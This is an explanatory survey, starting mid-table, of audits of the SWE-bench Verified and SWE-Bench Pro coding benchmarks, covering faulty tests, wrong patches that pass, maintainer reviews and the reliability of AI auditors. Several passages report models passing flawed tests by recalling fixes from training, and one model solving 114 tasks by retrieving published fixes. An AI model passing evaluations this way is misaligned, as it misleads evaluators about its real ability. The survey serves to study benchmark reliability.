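| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 | 16.4%, not counting flaws in the other 362 |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | 68 mismatched | 13.6% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | All 500 | 117 with overly strict tests | 23% |

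The counts differ partly because the auditors used different definitions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flags a task if even one reasonable fix would fail, whereas OpenAI counted only tasks it considered extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI's 16.4% seems a plausible estimate of the share of tasks with serious faults, but the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

### Passing a faulty test from memory

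Models soon scored far above 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. By September, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all with the same simple scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives 96.0%, averaged over five trials. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

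Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed, it passed the other 67.

A model can pass such a test by guessing the unstated detail, inferring it from the surrounding code, or recalling it from training. It could also look up the human fix if the test environment allows it. Epoch AI prevents this by blocking network access and deleting each project's history from after the issue.

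The clearest case of recall is django-14725, in which GPT-5.2 remembered `edit_only`, a parameter the task didn't state. It wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Because it was working on a development version of Django 4.1, it inferred that the code might predate the parameter and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behavior.

Contamination can inflate scores on any task, but it matters most when the tests are faulty. A capable model may solve a sound task without remembering anything, whereas memory may be the only reliable way to pass a task like django-14725, so passing reflects exposure to the benchmark more than programming skill. Suppose two models both solve all 418 tasks that have no known flaws. One passes none of the 82 flawed tasks, and the other passes 31 of them from memory. They score 83.6% and 89.8%, a gap slightly larger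 than the rise in the record score over the six months before the audit.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task to find out whether other companies' models had also been trained on the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patch and 15 turns to try different approaches. One model judged how much task-specific information the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

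All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change when given only the identifier of django-11099, the username task from the first section. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including a code comment word for word. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions. But OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models could recall, and persistent questioning does not measure how often a model uses what it remembers when asked to fix a bug.

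Anthropic investigated whether memorization explained Claude Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it was memorized. Anthropic then removed each task on which any model's patch looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, although it found signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder tasks.

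This is good evidence that most of the gain does not come from copying whole solutions. It is weaker evidence about faulty tests, because the filter checks for copied code and comments. A model that has memorized only the name `edit_only` can still generate the rest of the patch itself. Every passing patch has to contain that name, so it is impossible to tell from the patch alone whether the model memorized the name or inferred it.

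*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flags more than half of the 45 tasks that take over an hour, and the 30 best submissions in that study solved only 16% of the flagged ones on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro later passed all 45 in Vals AI's run. A flag means only that some reasonable fix would fail, so a strong model can pass many flagged tests by making the most natural choice. But the earlier agents had the same issues and code, and they usually missed what the tests required. DeepSeek V4 Pro must be better at writing the fixes, better at inferring the developers' choices, or more familiar with the solutions, but the scores alone don't show which.

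*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* proposes separating inference from recall by asking models for the unstated details, once with access to the project's code and once with only the issue text, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can supply an arbitrary function name without seeing the code has probably memorized it.

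## Wrong patches that pass the SWE-bench tests

To find false positives, researchers have to start from the patches that passed, not from failures as OpenAI's audit did.

Developers' tests are likely to let some wrong patches through. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change. They have little reason to test for mistakes that this change doesn't make.

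*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) was an early attempt to count such patches by reading them. Three authors separately compared the gold patch with each of 251 passing patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4 for the original SWE-bench. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. For the Verified subset, 25 of 112 patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete, compared with 27% for the original benchmark. OpenAI's 2024 screening therefore seems to have done little about false positives, which its annotators had not been asked to look for.

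Their best-known result is a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower score also excludes 82 patches for tasks whose issue or comments contained the solution. A copied solution shows little skill but can still be correct, so the fall doesn't measure grading errors alone.

The category of patches that change different files is also doubtful. An unrelated edit should not make a fail-to-pass test pass, so such a patch may fix the bug from another place. This doubt affects the results for a new set of 548 tasks that Aleithan and colleagues built. They judged that about 68% of the passing patches did not solve the issue, and they put more than half of those patches in this category.

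### The tests that SWE-bench skips

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied all 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified, running code rather than relying on reading alone.

Their first check used the projects' existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so all its pass-to-pass tests come from those files. A patch can therefore break a function whose tests are in another file and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every test file in the project, once with the gold patch and once with the agent's patch, and looked for tests that only the agent's patch failed. They repeated these tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude unstable ones, and ignored tests that only check formatting, such as those that reject trailing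 spaces.

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. Without them, the agents' scores drop by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, or 4.5 on average. In one case, django-13279, the issue asks Django to encode session data in an older format under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the graded tests but failed an existing test of the function that decodes the old format.

These 68 false positives are the best supported in any of the studies. The pull requests did not change the skipped test files, so nobody could have written those tests to fit the gold patch.

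### A patch that turns off a check

Developers' tests don't cover everything, so the second check generated new ones. A tool called PatchDiff prompts a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails, given the gold patch, the agent's patch and the surrounding code. To exclude chance results, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

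One of the wrong patches it exposed is CodeStory's solution to sympy-22714. Sympy's `Point2D` class represents a point in the plane and does not accept imaginary coordinates. The user who filed the issue had turned on `evaluate(False)`, a mode in which sympy leaves expressions unsimplified. Creating the point (1, 2) in this mode crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted."

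The faulty check calls `im(a)`, which gives the imaginary part of a coordinate `a`. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so sympy accepts the point. When simplification is off, `im(1)` stays an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true, so sympy rejects the point.

The gold patch changes the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only if sympy can determine that the imaginary part is nonzero. CodeStory's patch instead puts the whole check under `if evaluate:`, so sympy skips it when simplification is off. Both patches stop the crash and pass the benchmark's tests.

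PatchDiff's test creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. Sympy rejects this invalid point with the gold patch but creates it with CodeStory's patch. The issue doesn't mention imaginary inputs, but sympy already rejected them, and a correct patch must preserve that behavior.

### Different behavior is not always wrong

PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). In a later audit of such studies, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculate that 45 of these patches had also failed the developers' tests, so PatchDiff newly flagged 215.

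Not all 260 should be counted as wrong, because the gold patch is only one acceptable solution and settles many details that the issue leaves open. It can also include unrelated changes. A generated test may use an input that the program was never meant to handle, for which no behavior is wrong.

In matplotlib-25311, for example, saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure held a reference to its canvas, an object that Python could not save. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty on loading, a common way to handle such objects. The gold patch keeps the canvas accessible after loading. A test can easily distinguish the two patches, but the issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should remain accessible.

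Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect, 11 broke something that had worked before, as the sympy patch did, and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Three made unnecessary changes that caused harm, and two contained plain coding errors.

If 22 in 77 also holds for the rest, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Adding the 23 that failed developers' tests but that PatchDiff missed gives about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. The agents' average score was 58.5%, so it is inflated by about 6.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives 6.2, but its main text gives 6.4, which matches this calculation.)

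This estimate treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the estimate would be about 18 points. Some of the 594 patches that neither check flagged may also be wrong, especially since GPT-4o mini is a small model.

The false-positive rate p in the score formula is the share of *wrong* patches that pass, which is different from the 11%. If all the failed patches were wrong, p would be 6.4/(6.4 + 41.5), or about 13%.

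Research on older repair programs also shows why flagged patches need to be rechecked. Wu and colleagues describe a study of Java bugs in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labeled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 had been mislabeled and the other six were correct.

### Tests that ran but did not count

Some wrong patches passed because SWE-bench's script misread the test results. The script searches the text log of each test run for test names and outcomes, using patterns written for each project. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it misread many entries.

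In Django's log, for example, a test can take two lines, with its name on the first and a description and the result on the second. The parser read the description as the name. For django-13710, it listed a pass-to-pass test called "Regression for #9362" instead of `test_immutable_content_type`. When the list of required tests is wrong, a patch can fail a test that the script never looks up.

Correcting the parser changed the lists for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, but only 79 patches from the 45 agents on the leaderboard went from pass to fail, an average of fewer than two per agent.

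*UTBoost* also adds tests written by GPT-4o, which picks a suitable place in the project's code and writes the test there. When the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found insufficient tests in 26 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. In seaborn-3010, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but in the original test `x` and `y` had missing values only at the same positions. One agent's patch removed missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths.

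Together, the two repairs exposed 169 wrongly passed patches in Verified, including two that both repairs caught. The repairs changed 11 of the 45 ranks and left the top two agents, previously 0.8 points apart, tied at 53.6%.

These repairs still missed many errors. Both this study and the previous one checked the same version of OpenHands, which had scored 53.0%. *UTBoost* lowered that score to 51.8% by removing six patches, while the previous study removed 19 by running the skipped developer tests.

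### Wrong patches written on purpose

Boxi Yu, the lead author of *UTBoost*, took a more aggressive approach in a second project. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a model attack the tests by writing wrong patches that would pass them. The procedure, which uses GPT-5, works as follows:

1. The model writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. It then adds tests for code connected to the fix that the new tests don't yet reach.
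2. It writes up to two variants of the gold patch per task that behave differently but still pass the original tests.
3. Three model verdicts, combined by majority vote, decide whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch.
4. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If a harmless variant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

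The task in astropy-14365 is to make the Astropy library ignore capitalization when it reads a type of data file in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. The model wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the original tests use only the first two spellings.

*SWE-ABS* then regraded 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, with at least one failure on 251 of the 500 tasks. By comparison, *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches. The average score fell by 14.6 points. (The method also found many low-coverage tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark.)

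The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved from second to first with 65.4%. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores all lay between 70.4% and 78.8%, so a few patches could move an agent several places. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was still 0.82, where 1 would mean no change.

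If all 2,184 rejected patches and all the patches that failed the original tests are wrong, the false-positive rate p for these agents is about 36%, compared with 13% in the earlier study. The rate may be higher because newer agents' mistakes are harder to catch or because *SWE-ABS* searches more thoroughly, but *SWE-ABS* may also reject correct patches.

### The cost of stricter tests

Adding tests can never raise a score because, as Wu and colleagues point out, any patch that passes the larger set must also pass the original tests. So a drop in scores doesn't show that the new tests are good, since bad tests would lower scores too.

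Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the gold patch, even though their method includes a step for removing such details. In pytest-7205, for example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and happens to limit the text to 42 characters. One of the new tests enforced that limit, so it would reject a correct fix that used the display function's normal limit of 240.

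The researchers revised or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Without the 53 tasks, they found 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%) and an average drop of 11.2 points. The 53 tasks account for 501 rejections, or 23% of the total, although they make up only 11% of the benchmark. Some of the revised tests may still be too strict, or these tasks may involve more details that an agent can get wrong.

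*SWE-ABS* reports a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500), but this is the share of tasks with tests that can reject correct patches. Measuring the false-negative rate would require a set of patches known to be correct. A manual review of 100 rejected patches doesn't give the rate either, because the reviewers sorted the patches by type of error, finding 47 with faulty logic and 35 incomplete fixes, and had no category for correct patches rejected by mistake.

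The study's opening example shows why such a category is needed. In django-10973, the issue asks Django to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail a new test that supplies a number as the password. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django is supposed to accept a number there, which the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarizes it, doesn't mention.

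Other rejections are much clearer. For django-16527, a button that creates a new object should appear for users who have permission to add objects, but one agent's patch also required permission to change existing objects. For sphinx-8265, another agent's patch turned the Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

The new tests remove between 53 and 92 solved tasks from each of the 30 agents' totals. The loosened tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* would have added between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of 30 leading submissions. Both corrections are probably too large, but they suggest that errors in one direction offset a good part of the errors in the other. An audit that corrects only one kind of error can therefore make a score less accurate.

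### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 Verified tasks, produced by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR didn't tell them the source of any patch.

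The reviewers approved only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. Standards vary between reviewers and change over time, so METR used this figure as its baseline and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on roughly 57% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 22%, a gap of 34.9 points. The maintainers approved about four in ten of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten human fixes. Adjusting for the approval rate of human fixes raises the 22% to about 32%, and METR puts the remaining gap at 24.2 points.

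METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human fixes. The true approval rate for human fixes could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a large gap of roughly 17 to 30 points.

Not all of the 24 points are grading errors. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a wrong patch. Code that is wordy or ignores a project's conventions may still be correct, and SWE-bench has never been presented as a test of style.

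The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional failures. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many former test failures became patches whose only fault was poor quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

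The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, which gives some idea of how much minor objections matter. When METR counted every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the unscaled gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Many rejected patches were therefore nearly ready, but many others needed substantial work. The rating doesn't separate functional problems from stylistic ones, so it can't be used to calculate the false-positive rate.

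The review conditions may have affected the results in both directions. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, so they may have missed bugs or suspected ones that weren't there. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models could not write patches that maintainers would accept.

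METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, so this check is weak evidence against the audits that found many overly strict tests. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failed patches, the true gap is smaller.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Merge rates rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The gap also widened over time for Sphinx and pytest but narrowed for scikit-learn.

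METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because most Verified tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths. METR found no reliable difference in how fast the two horizons grew.

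## What several audits found in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, and the gold patches often change several files.

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro still come from the history of real projects, whose developers wrote the hidden tests to confirm one particular fix. To try to prevent false negatives, the benchmark gives the model more information. Each task has a human-written problem description, a list of requirements, and a section with the names and arguments of new functions. If pylint-4551 had been written this way, its text should have named `get_annotation`.

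This works only if the writers notice every detail the tests enforce and describe it correctly without giving away the solution.

### Where the written requirements fail

One task asks for a method that turns table-of-contents entries into lines of text. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the task to the book catalog OpenLibrary. The task text specifies the format down to single spaces, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* pointed out in July 2026 that a model following the text exactly fails.

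A task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes, requires code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the code can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder, which is `Sample.app` in the hidden test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that two agent setups wrote code that did this and returned "Sample.app". The test requires "Sample" because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending, a step the task description never mentions.

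Other task descriptions give too much detail about the solution. One task for the encrypted email service Tutanota specified which error-handling block to change, in which function and around which call. This makes the task easier than the original work was, though it doesn't make the tests wrong. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, calls this "requirements inflation". In its sample of 100 randomly chosen tasks, many requirements describe details of the gold patch that no test checks.

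A clearer task description can't fix a test that requires the wrong behavior. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected this, but SWE-Bench Pro uses the tests from before the correction. One of them checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false", so a correct solution fails.

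The forum post also reports many tests that check too little. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with just an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so a patch that requires one could still pass.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter on the task texts, the tests and models' attempts, and it flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two reviews then covered these 286.

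In the first review, agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that would settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). For the second review, OpenAI had five experienced engineers look at each task. They formed an opinion from the task text, the tests and the gold patch before reading the filter's analysis, and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

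OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, without naming a replacement.

OpenAI counts 249 of the 286 tasks as broken and doesn't explain what happened to the other 37, even though it reports that "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The filter probably missed low-coverage tests in particular, because it relied partly on failed attempts, and incorrect solutions that pass such tests aren't recorded as failures.

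Among the flagged tasks, the two reviews disagreed most about low test coverage. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

### The repaired version

In October 2026, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues describe two AI audits that covered all 731 tasks. For one, an agent compared each task's text with its tests and gold patch. For the other, the team ran four agent setups on every task and had a model decide whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. Together the two audits flagged 200 tasks. (It is a coincidence that OpenAI also arrived at 200. The audits were separate.)

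Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags. Their rule was that the text must state any behavior that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, without describing how the patch implements it. They did not change tests to match a text. If the fault was in the tests, they removed the task.

A final review of the whole set led to changes in another 340 tasks. In total, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, a combined 480 (66%).

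| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the text doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Mostly, incomplete patches pass |
| Faulty grading script or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
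| Text gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The largest group of errors is unrelated to the task requirements. For one flipt task, every correct patch has to update a sample configuration file that the test patch also changes. The old grading script tried to apply the test patch on top of the model's version of the file, failed, and marked the task as unsolved. Failures of this type caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to be marked as unsolved. Sixteen of the removed tasks listed a whole test file as a single required test, so one unrelated or unstable test in that file could make a correct patch fail.

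The team checked rewritten texts by *blind re-implementation*. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team accepted the rewrite only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

Blind re-implementation is a much better check than running the tests on both the old code and the gold patch, because it shows that someone who doesn't know the gold patch can pass. But it tries each text only once, so a text that 30% of competent engineers would misread still has a 70% chance of passing the check. It also can't expose low-coverage tests, since good solutions pass those too.

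The rewritten tasks let models try again after someone has added the missing details, a comparison the original SWE-bench lacked. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 rewritten texts. All of the earlier agent setups had failed 18 of these tasks, and all of the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18, including the vuls task. Some of the frontier systems are newer than the earlier setups, and a rewritten text may tell a model more than a competent engineer would need. Still, the jump from no successes to complete success on those 15 tasks is hard to explain unless the missing details were the main obstacle.

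On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four. The weakest of the 11 tested systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 87.2%. Each task is solved by at least one system, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a model could pass an unsolvable task by remembering the fix, and they acknowledge that their setup doesn't rule out memorization.

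The high scores are also weak evidence about false positives, because the engineers added one assertion but no new tests, and removed only the low-coverage tasks that someone had noticed.

Another group published a smaller revision called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to the summary in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the group collected 119 tasks that others had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too strict. Dan and colleagues report that the group checked the revisions by running models on them. This is cheaper than hiring a second engineer, but it is a weaker check because a model may have been trained on the solution.

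### Why the counts run from 12% to 66%

Two more audits covered all 731 tasks. The two model judges of *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 258 of them for overly strict tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses a Claude Opus 4.7 agent to inspect a task's text, tests and reference solution. They applied it to 168 benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, it found major faults in 85 tasks and only minor ones in another 142.

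| Audit | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Major faults | 85 | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | Reported tasks that it revised | 102 | 14% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Major or minor faults | 227 | 31% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix | 258 | 35% |
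| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Any repair specific to the task, or removal | 480 | 66% |

The audits' results differ mostly because they define faults differently. Auto Benchmark Audit calls a fault major if no amount of expertise could make up for what the text omits. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require, but some developers would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* uses a broader definition that includes many minor faults. Adding minor faults raises Auto Benchmark Audit's figure from 12% to 31%, close to the other audit's 35%.

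The 258 flagged tasks divide the same way. For 115 of them (16% of the benchmark), the judges concluded that the tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. For the other 143, the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as a particular wording or order.

The 66% for V2 includes 223 tasks in which the team changed only the grading files, often so that the script runs the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. This prevents a correct patch from failing because unrelated tests run out of time or memory. Most of these tasks may already have produced the right verdict most of the time, so the 66% is not the share of wrongly graded tasks. V2 has 190 tasks, or 26%, with unstated requirements, contradictions or insufficient tests, which are roughly the faults OpenAI looked for. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents,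 though the two sets may contain different tasks.

The results also depend on who reviews the tasks. Out of the same 286 tasks, OpenAI's engineers judged 49 more to be broken than its agents and researcher did. This may be because the agents searched the project's code for conventions that would tell a developer what to do, while the engineers worked mainly from the task text, the tests and the gold patch. A requirement that looks arbitrary in the test file can be obvious from the neighboring code.

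Some audits examined only part of the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro Verified started from public reports, so its 14% is a minimum. OpenAI's counts could not exceed the 286 tasks its filter had flagged. A reader who replied to the forum post had audited the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

Most of these results fit an estimate that between a quarter and a third of the benchmark's tasks have faults in their text or tests that would make some competent developers fail. Probably about half as many tasks are close to impossible.

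The two automatic audits that covered both benchmarks found more faults in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 35% of tasks in Pro and 23% in Verified, and Auto Benchmark Audit found major faults in 12% and 4%, respectively. Annotators had screened Verified and removed its worst tasks. The code changes in Pro are also larger, so there are more details that its tests can check too strictly. Pro's written requirements did not make up for these disadvantages.

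### Testing the 70% ceiling

The software vendor Hyrax (2026) says OpenAI described a "noise ceiling" of about 70%, above which scores would reflect the benchmark's errors more than the models' ability. OpenAI's report contains no such figure. It appears to come from subtracting the 30% of tasks that are broken from 100%.

Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% assumes that a good model must fail every broken task. Tasks with low-coverage tests have to be left out of that share, because those tests let incomplete fixes pass and so raise scores. The figures from OpenAI's agents then give 27.4% − 4.1% = 23.3%, for a ceiling of about 77%. The engineers' figures give 34.1% − 9.4% = 24.7%, for a ceiling of about 75%. The two reviews therefore differ by 1.4 percentage points on the faults that lower scores, compared with 6.7 points on the total.

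But OpenAI also reports that models had already reached 80.3% on the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, 26 more than the 561 that a 77% ceiling allows. The ceiling already counts all 561 of the other tasks as passed, including any false positives, so the 26 extra passes must come from the roughly 170 tasks whose faults should have made the model fail.

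The model probably passed more than 26 of the 170 faulty tasks, because no model solves every sound task. If it solved 95% of the 561 sound tasks, it would have to have passed 54 of the faulty ones, or about one in three.

This is plausible even for a model that works honestly, because a strong model often makes the same natural choice as the developer. The best submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed a similar share of the tasks that *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged there. In SWE-Bench Pro, at least one of the earlier agent setups had passed 9 of the 27 tasks whose texts Dan and colleagues later rewrote. Some of the tasks that OpenAI labeled as flawed may also have been sound.

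Memory could also help a model pass, as it did with `edit_only` in SWE-bench Verified. Some models passed tasks by retrieving the published fix instead of writing their own. In one test by Dan and colleagues, a model solved 114 tasks this way, or 16% of the benchmark.

So neither 70% nor 77% is a limit on the scores models can get. The highest score correct work alone can earn is harder to determine. It is above 77% if natural choices often lead to correct patches that pass the faulty tests, and it falls if the 445 unreviewed tasks contain more tests that reject correct work. The 80.3% can't be used to determine it, because that figure reflects natural choices, memory and retrieval in unknown proportions.

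### How far to trust AI auditors

AI agents did much of the work in all of the large audits, mainly because they are cheap. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues put the average cost at about 60 cents per task, so auditing all of SWE-Bench Pro would cost roughly $440. The low cost is useful only if the faults the agents flag are mostly real and they miss few others.

Most flags seem to be at least partly right. The V2 engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks they checked, and 26 of the rejected flags were for text that supposedly gave away the solution. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 56 major faults their tool reported in 12 other benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

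OpenAI reported that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories the agents had assigned in 74% of cases. The Decoder described this as the agents and engineers agreeing in 74% of cases, which is easy to misread as agreement on whether a task was faulty at all. That agreement must have been higher, because "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label. The engineers could also consult the automatic analysis before they chose a label, so the two reviews were not fully independent.

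Missed faults are harder to count, because counting them requires a list of faults that someone else found. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues got such a list from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had fixed 21 faults without seeing the audit. The tool had found 14 of these faults, giving the same cause as the maintainers, and had partly described another three.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduced Task Verification Bench, which tests whether auditors flag faulty benchmark tasks for the right reason. It uses faults that benchmark makers acknowledged when they updated their tasks, and gives the auditor only the original versions. An auditor might flag a task because its text seems vague when the real fault is a missing package. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success overstates the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points.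 When Park required the correct cause, an agent with GPT-5.4 found only 35–60% of the faults.

When an agent flags a faulty task for the wrong reason, the mistake does limited harm to a count of faulty tasks, but an engineer who relied on that reason to repair the task would fix the wrong thing. Park concludes that such agents can help people decide which tasks to examine but can't replace human reviewers.

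Letting the auditor run the code did not always help. With access to the grading setup, GPT-5.4 tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own solution. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* looks for only one type of fault, but this caution still applies because the paper measured its judges by flags alone. On its test set, the judges flagged 97% of the overly strict tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% (35 of 45) of those from SWE-Bench Pro. The longer texts in SWE-Bench Pro may explain the difference, since a judge can more easily assume a detail is specified when the text lists many others.

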